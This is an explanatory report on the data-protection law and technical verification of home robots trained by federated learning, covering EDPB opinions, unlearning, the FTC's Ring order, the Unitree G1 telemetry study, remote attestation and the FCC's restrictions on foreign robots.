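A maker usually knows which robot sent an update, and so whose account it came from. It is harder to say whether the update relates to anyone. A LoRA update for π0.5 is a list of 120 million numbers in which a reader would not recognize a household. But in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Researchers have reconstructed faces from updates based on single photographs, which supports treating updates in general as personal data.

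The maker's best reply is that nobody has reconstructed a home from a VLA update after hundreds of training steps. If nobody can learn anything about a person from an update, it is arguably not personal data. The argument is reasonable, but the maker would need evidence from its own model, and a new attack could undermine it.

Deleting the account number may not be enough to make an update anonymous. Liu and colleagues' method of grouping clients showed that an update can contain information about the place it came from. If a server can recognize the same home from one night to the next, it can single out that home without knowing the address.

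The GDPR protects individuals, not households, so whether an update is personal data can depend on who lives in the home. An update from someone who lives alone points to one person, while an update from a family of five may not single out any of them. The EDPB advises companies to treat a collection that mixes personal and anonymous data as personal data unless they handle the anonymous part separately, so a robot maker would be wise to treat every home's update as personal.

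### A sum of many updates

Adding updates together doesn't automatically make them anonymous. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, a server that has the sum of all the updates and the sum of all but one can subtract to get the remaining update.

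Secure aggregation is designed to keep the second sum from the server. But a robot maker also writes the robots' software, so it could in principle release a version that discloses the masks. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey laws that are properly enforced, but it gives much less weight to contracts and warns against relying on a company's lack of motive. A promise never to unmask updates therefore adds little. It would help more if the maker couldn't change the software without outsiders noticing.

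The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference about someone depends on her data by comparing the results with and without her records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge. Differential privacy is defined by a similar comparison, so there is a good argument that a sum of model updates with strong noise is anonymous, provided the noise protects all the data from a home and not just one demonstration.

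Deciding how much noise is enough takes judgment. A maker could argue that training with an ε of 1 reveals little about the people in a home, but it isn't clear that the remaining risk is insignificant. Makers with small fleets have the weakest case, because the noise they need may ruin the model.

### The released model

The EDPB considers a trained model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk, for every person in the training data, that someone extracts their personal data from the weights or that the model outputs it in response to queries. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use. A home robot's model may run on thousands of robots whose owners could try to copy it, so a maker should probably test it almost as thoroughly as a publicly available one.

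The EDPB's list of attacks to test includes membership inference, which worked well on the VLAs that Peng and colleagues trained on small sets of demonstrations. A successful attack does not settle the legal question, because knowing that a maker trained on a clip may have no effect on the people in it. Still, a maker with similar results would struggle to prove that its model is anonymous. Passing the tests would show only that the model resists those attacks.

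In 2024, before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data at all. Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling interprets the GDPR, but both suggest that a model's legal status will depend more on what it can reproduce than on how its developer describes it.

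### Reading data from the robot

The ePrivacy Directive protects the device as well as the person, so anonymising data doesn't avoid its consent rule. The rule covers storing information, personal or not, on a user's equipment and "the gaining of access to information already stored" there, as quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*. The other conditions, according to DataGuidance, are that the equipment belongs to a user or subscriber and that the access or storage takes place in the context of communications services on a public network. A home robot with an internet connection would normally meet them.

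Federated learning involves three operations on the robot, and the rule affects each of them differently:

- **Storing the shared model.** This puts information on the owner's device. The maker can probably rely on the exception for a service the owner requested if the robot needs the model for chores, but not if the copy is there only for training.
- **Training on local recordings.** If nothing leaves the robot and the training adapts it to the owner's home, the maker gains no access to the recordings. It can also argue that the owner asked for this.
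- **Sending the update.** The maker receives information from the device in order to improve a model for other people, so it would probably need consent.

Under the EDPB's guidelines on the directive, it counts as access when a company's software processes data on a device and sends back the result, even if the device produced the information itself. This applies to model updates too, although a maker might object that an update wasn't "already stored" because it didn't exist until the robot computed it. EDPB chair Anu Talus presented the treatment of local processing as a way to stop companies from circumventing consent, according to EFDPO's *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy Directive*.

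The guidelines do not bind courts, and lawyers have criticized their breadth. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that reading "storage", "information" and "access" so widely could have unintended consequences. One such consequence is that a maker needs much the same permission to collect a noisy update as raw video, which weakens its legal incentive to choose the more private method.

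### An owner who withdraws after 50 rounds

Suppose 10,000 homes take part in 100 planned rounds of training, and one owner withdraws consent after round 50. The robot can stop taking part immediately and delete its training files. If the server stored the home's LoRA updates, it can delete all 50, which total about 12 gigabytes. If the system used secure aggregation, the server never had the home's individual updates, so it has none to delete. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the owner can ask the maker to erase personal data that it no longer has a legal basis to keep. This does not include the trained model if the model is anonymous.

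The home's influence remains in the weights, and the maker couldn't remove it by subtracting the home's updates, even if it had kept them. An example with two homes and a one-parameter model shows why. The value that best fits home A's recordings is 8, and the value that best fits home B's is 0. In each round, each home moves the parameter halfway from the shared value to its own best value, and the server averages the two results.

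| Round | Shared value at start | A's update | B's update | Shared value at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | +3 | −1 | 3 |

Home A's updates of 4 and 3 each counted for half, so A contributed 3.5. Subtracting that from the final value of 3 leaves −0.5, but the value would have stayed at 0 if home B had trained alone. The subtraction fails because B's second update was partly a reaction to A's first. After 50 rounds, every other home's updates contain such reactions.

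Retraining from the beginning without the home's data is the reliable solution. At one round a night, repeating the 50 rounds would take 50 nights, and the other homes would need to have kept their old recordings. If 1% of owners withdrew each month, the maker would get 100 such requests a month. It couldn't retrain for each one, but it could retrain for them in batches, perhaps twice a year. Saved versions of the model would help only with homes that joined late, because the maker could restart from a version saved before they joined.

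Unlearning is an alternative that takes less computation. The maker trains the existing model a little further to suppress what it learned from particular recordings, and can then repeat a membership test. If the test now does no better than chance, that particular attack no longer works, but a better one might. The EDPB lists unlearning among the measures that can reduce harm to people, but says only that such techniques "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

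Retraining gives stronger evidence because the new model is trained without the recordings, assuming that the maker's records are accurate and that the model it started from wasn't trained on the recordings either. But the new model may behave almost exactly like the old one, since it learned the same chores from thousands of other homes' data. An owner therefore can't tell from the robot's behavior whether the maker kept its promise. Neither method removes copies of the old model that someone has already taken.

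If a model's original training was unlawful, a European regulator can, under the EDPB's opinion, order the erasure of part or all of the dataset, or of the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A maker that proves its model is anonymous can generally keep using it even if the training broke the law, although the regulator can still penalize the training.

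### The Ring case

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models because of how the companies obtained the training data, without having to show that the models contained any of it. The closest precedent for home robots is the 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Customers used Ring's indoor cameras as baby monitors and put them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

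The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017, Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's video, whether or not they needed it. Over three months that year, one employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first called it normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring eventually fired the man.

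Ring then restricted access in stages, but in 2018 another employee spied on a coworker, and a third gave information about a customer's recordings to her former husband. The FTC alleges that Ring does not know how often employees misused their access, because it did not monitor access properly until February 2019. Outsiders also used stolen or guessed passwords in attacks that affected more than 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020.

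Staff also watched customers' videos for a business reason: they labeled people and objects in them to train Ring's algorithms. Until December 2017, Ring's terms included a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but no mention that people would review them. The FTC considered this inadequate notice, and any robot maker whose policy relies on a similar phrase could face the same objection.

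Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid $5.8 million for customer refunds, as Security Magazine's *FTC* reports. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) gave Ring 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and labeled, and 90 days to delete face data from that period and any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part from review and annotation" of those recordings. Staff may now view private recordings only for a few listed reasons, such as a legal demand, or with the customer's express consent, which does not include accepting general terms of use.

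The words "in part" matter most for a shared robot model, because a similar order could cover the entire model even if only 1% of the labeled recordings were unlawful. But Ring's order applies only to models that the company can reasonably identify, and it lets the company keep one if deletion is technically infeasible and its chief executive explains why under oath. A maker with poor records of its training data could therefore have to delete less than one with good records. The definition also requires that people reviewed the recordings, so it would not cover federated training in which nobody saw them, though a future order could use different wording.

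The FTC had imposed this remedy before its case against Ring. In 2021, it ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition in December 2023 over its use of facial recognition on shoppers. Amazon's 2023 settlement over its Alexa voice assistant was milder on this point. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) reports that Amazon must delete certain children's accounts, voice recordings and location data, and may not use them for training.

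More recent cases give makers less reason to fear losing a model. In September 2025, the FTC announced a settlement with Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, over an app that allegedly let another company collect children's locations. Apitor had to delete data, but the case didn't involve a trained model. That December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI policy. The order concerned fake reviews rather than privacy, but the reversal suggests the agency has become more reluctant to restrict AI products.

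## How can outsiders check what a robot sends?

An owner or researcher can usually see where a robot sends data and how much, but not what the data contains. This makes rules on consent and deletion hard to enforce. The best-known attempt to read the data is a 2025 study of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, by the security company Alias Robotics.

### The Unitree study

On September 9, 2025, Alias recorded ten minutes of the G1's outgoing messages before the robot encrypted them. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the messages contained battery voltages, the robot's tilt, the positions of more than 20 joints, the programs it was running and how much memory they used. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the robot sent about 4.5 kilobytes of this data every five minutes. The robot connected within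 five seconds of starting up, and Alias found no notice, consent screen or way to opt out.

This is light telemetry, similar to Spot's metrics. The suggestion that the G1 also sends sound, video and maps caused the alarm. Alias saw data from the microphones, camera and laser scanner moving between programs inside the robot, along with software that could stream video to the cloud. The longer report's summary lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmitted. But in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, leaves out this caveat and presents the transfer of audio to distant servers as something researchers had reported.

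The byte counts help to settle part of the question. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, an average of

(187,378 + 27,301) × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,900 bits per second.

A single camera's compressed video takes about 5 million bits per second, far more than the G1 sent, so the robot was not streaming video during the test. It could still have sent a few small photographs or some heavily compressed speech. The messages it sent every five minutes account for at most 14 kilobytes, which leaves most of the data unexplained. Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main server. At that rate, the robot would have sent 77 megabytes during the test, about 400 times the reported total. The rate may be the connection's speed at a single moment.

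Alias reported its findings to Unitree before publishing them. According to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, the company replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates. It is unclear whether the fixes changed the telemetry or only repaired flaws that intruders could exploit. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* reports that Makris and Finisterre were unhappy with how Unitree had responded to a separate flaw they found.

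Nobody appears to have published the same measurement on newer software. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, notes that the public evidence still rests mainly on these two papers. Alias also develops AI security software and recommends such software as the defense. That is a reason to be wary of its more dramatic language, but not to doubt its byte counts.

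### What each check can prove

Traffic analysis is the easiest check, because an owner can do a simple version by reading upload totals on a home router. It works well for catching large discrepancies. If a maker promises to upload only short clips of failures, but the router records 27 gigabytes of uploads a day, the promise is false. But a maker that claims to use federated learning could send short video clips instead of model updates without changing the totals. A LoRA update for π0.5 is 0.24 gigabytes, the same as about two minutes of video from three cameras.

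A robot can also bypass the router. 1X's NEO has a 5G connection, which an owner can't easily monitor. A server's address doesn't show who can read the data, either. The G1's settings list one server for China and another for the rest of the world, but a Chinese company could be subject to Chinese law wherever its server is.

A robot that sends no video during a week of monitoring may still be able to send it. iTiger describes an earlier case in which hackers obtained keys to a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dogs and could watch video from the robots. An owner who had monitored a Go1 beforehand might have seen nothing unusual.

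Inspecting a robot can reveal the contents of its messages, as it did with the G1, but the findings apply only to the software version inspected, because an update can change what the robot sends. Makers can also hinder inspection. The G1 encrypts its settings and restarts the telemetry programs if someone stops them, and Boston Dynamics encrypts Spot's service logs. CIIRC suggests testing a robot before putting it to work and keeping it on a separate network that blocks all traffic except approved connections. Taking the robot offline gives the most protection, but the owner loses updates and remote control. A hospital might accept that, but few families would set up a separate network for a home robot.

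In the EU, owners can request a copy of their personal data, and companies normally have a month to respond. The copy shows only what the maker admits to holding, so it is more useful when compared with a router log of how much the robot uploaded. If the robot uploaded 20 gigabytes in March and the copy contains 200 megabytes, the maker should explain the difference, although it may have deleted the rest.

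An auditor can inspect the servers themselves, but an audit checks only what its scope includes. A maker that keeps every customer's video forever could still pass an audit of its defenses against intruders. Before relying on an audit, a buyer would need to know which robot and software version it covered, and whether the auditor examined the training data. Some robots have had no public audit. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* found none for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog. It also found no published vulnerabilities, but that may only be because no outsider has looked for them.

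### Hardware that identifies its own software

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another which program it is running. A robot could use it to check a maker's server before sending anything:

1. The maker publishes the server's program and records its fingerprint in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. The fingerprint is a number computed from the code, and any change to the code produces a different one.
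2. When the server starts, its processor computes the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded.
3. The robot sends a new random number, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the random number, the fingerprint and the program's encryption key, using a secret that the chip's manufacturer built into it.
5. The robot checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If both are in order, it encrypts its data so that only that program can read it.

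Anyone can compile the published code and compare fingerprints. If the maker switched to a different program, the robot would not send its data.

Google uses a system like this, confidential federated computing, to find words missing from its Gboard keyboard. Despite the name, phones upload encrypted data instead of training on it locally. The server can process the data only with approved code, which adds noise for differential privacy before releasing any results. A robot maker could use the same approach to train on pooled video that none of its staff could watch. This would avoid the loss of precision that averaging caused in Duan and colleagues' tests. But its engineers couldn't watch the robots' failures, and training a VLA takes far more computing power than counting words.

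Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple promises to keep nothing after answering. This would suit a robot that needs a cloud model to choose its movements, but it wouldn't help with training, which has to keep at least what the model learns from the data.

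Both systems have weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from Intel and AMD chips and forge attestations. Chipmakers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks, yet the company running the servers has physical access to them. Apple uses its own chips, so outsiders have to trust Apple for the hardware as well as the software, and it has published the source code for only some components.

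A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the code is harmless either, so somebody competent still has to read it. The robot's maker also writes the software that checks the server, and that software could send a second copy of the video somewhere else. To rule this out, the robot would have to attest to its own code, and the maker would have to let researchers inspect that code. No robot maker appears to offer owners attestation for either the server or the robot.

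### Rules that outsiders could enforce

Some proposed rules are much easier to enforce than others, because a violation would be visible from outside the company.

| Rule | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No uploads by default | Traffic from a new robot | Little, unless chores need a cloud model |
| Separate consent for service and training | The setup screens | Whether the maker obeys a refusal |
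| Visible recording signal | Whether the light works | What the robot saves or sends |
| Fixed retention | Replies to access requests | Copies the maker doesn't disclose |
| Deletion on sale | Used robots; court filings | Backups and trained models |
| Reports of government requests | Whether the maker publishes them | Requests it omits or may not mention |

A ban on uploads by default would be the easiest rule to enforce, because a testing laboratory could buy a robot, leave the settings alone and see what it sends. China's rules for car data take this approach. 1X, by contrast, collects training data by default, and the main argument against a ban is Børnich's claim that the company can't improve NEO without owners' data. Robots that run on a cloud model would need an exception, and the laboratory would then have to distinguish images sent for a chore from images sent for training.

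European regulators already expect companies to ask for separate consent for each purpose. The Council of the EU's position on the Digital Omnibus would weaken this expectation for AI training, a change the privacy group noyb opposes. An owner who had refused consent for training could run a membership test, which checks whether a model was trained on particular data, though a positive result would be evidence rather than proof.

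The Irish and Italian data protection authorities support recording lights, and in 2021 they asked Facebook to show that the small light on its camera glasses was noticeable enough. No robot maker seems to oppose such lights publicly. But a home robot's cameras are on whenever it works, so a guest learns very little from a light that means "camera on". A light that means "saving" or "sending" would be more useful but harder to trust, because only software can track what the robot saves, whereas a maker can wire a "camera on" light to the camera's power supply so that software can't turn it off.

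In 2025 the FTC changed its children's privacy rule to forbid covered online services from keeping children's data indefinitely. A robot sold to adults would often fall outside the rule. Makers that train repeatedly on old recordings would probably resist a short retention limit, but Boston Dynamics' six-month rule for service logs shows that some limit is workable.

The closest precedent for requiring a company to delete data when it is sold is the bankruptcy of the DNA testing company 23andMe. In June 2025, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their express consent. The bankruptcy court nevertheless approved a sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, which promised to honor the existing privacy policy. Creditors of a failed robot startup would probably fight a deletion rule, because the startup's recordings might be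 among its most valuable assets. The rule would also have to cover changes of ownership, as at iRobot, and not just sales of data.

Used robots are a simpler case. Researchers at Northeastern University, including Dennis Giese, bought 86 used Amazon Echo Dot speakers and found that 61% of the sellers had not reset them. Automatically deleting everything when a new owner registers the robot would work better than an instruction in the manual to reset it.

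The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long pressed technology companies to publish counts of government requests for data. Outsiders can see whether a robot maker publishes these counts, but they can't tell whether the counts are complete. American companies can report national security requests only in broad ranges, and a court can forbid them from mentioning a particular request.

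### Security labels

Product-security labels cover a narrower set of problems, such as weak passwords and missing updates. The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected consumer products. Its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 after the government began investigating the company's ties to China. No home robot appears to carry the mark.

Since August 2025, European rules have required wireless products that connect to the internet to include safeguards for personal data, although makers can often assess their own products. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, which would have been valuable in the Ecovacs case. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords since 2024 and requires makers to state how long they will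 provide security updates.

A buyer could not learn from any of these schemes whether a robot is designed to upload kitchen video. A label could provide this information if it listed what data the robot sends out of the home by default, and a laboratory could check at least how much data it sends.

### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". Most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes warnings from national security agencies that such robots collect data that could help "malign actors to surveil Americans", and that someone could take control of the robots remotely.

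According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the category covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, sense their surroundings, connect to a network and can operate away from a person. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that the category includes robot vacuums. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes part of the government's evidence, an incident in which one person gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. The incident looks like the DJI Romo case, but the vacuums in that case were spread across 24 countries.

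Whether a robot counts as foreign depends on where it is built, not on where the company comes from or where the data goes. An American company's robot counts as foreign if a factory in China assembles it. For most products, domestic parts must also make up more than 65% of the cost, but Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf goods.

The restriction does little for the privacy of people who already own robots. They can keep using them, and stores can keep selling models approved earlier, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that those robots can receive software updates until at least January 1, 2029. Hardware is harder to change because even minor modifications may need an approval that the FCC can no longer give, Morrison Foerster warns. A foreign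 maker might therefore be unable to add a camera shutter or an attestation chip to a robot already on sale.

Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. They must disclose their owners and components and, as *Covered List Roundup* also notes, commit to moving production to the United States. Neither account suggests that they must publish what their robots send. *Your Husqvarna Robot Lawn Mower May Have Been Illegal In The US* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that Husqvarna's European-built lawn mowers received clearance in September. *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (Collins, 2026) reports that the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver in October to avoid disrupting chip production.

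The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* makes a reasonable case for restricting foreign robots instead of regulating their data. It argues that keeping data in the United States would address only telemetry, and only if the robot had no hidden channel to its maker. A foreign maker could still disable its robots or take control of them. However, the restriction also protects American companies from cheaper competitors, as a Morningstar analyst points out in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). China accounted for about 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025.

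The companies behind the Roomba leak and the Ring case were both American. A robot built in the United States could upload as much video from a bedroom as one built in China, but the FCC's restriction would not apply to it.
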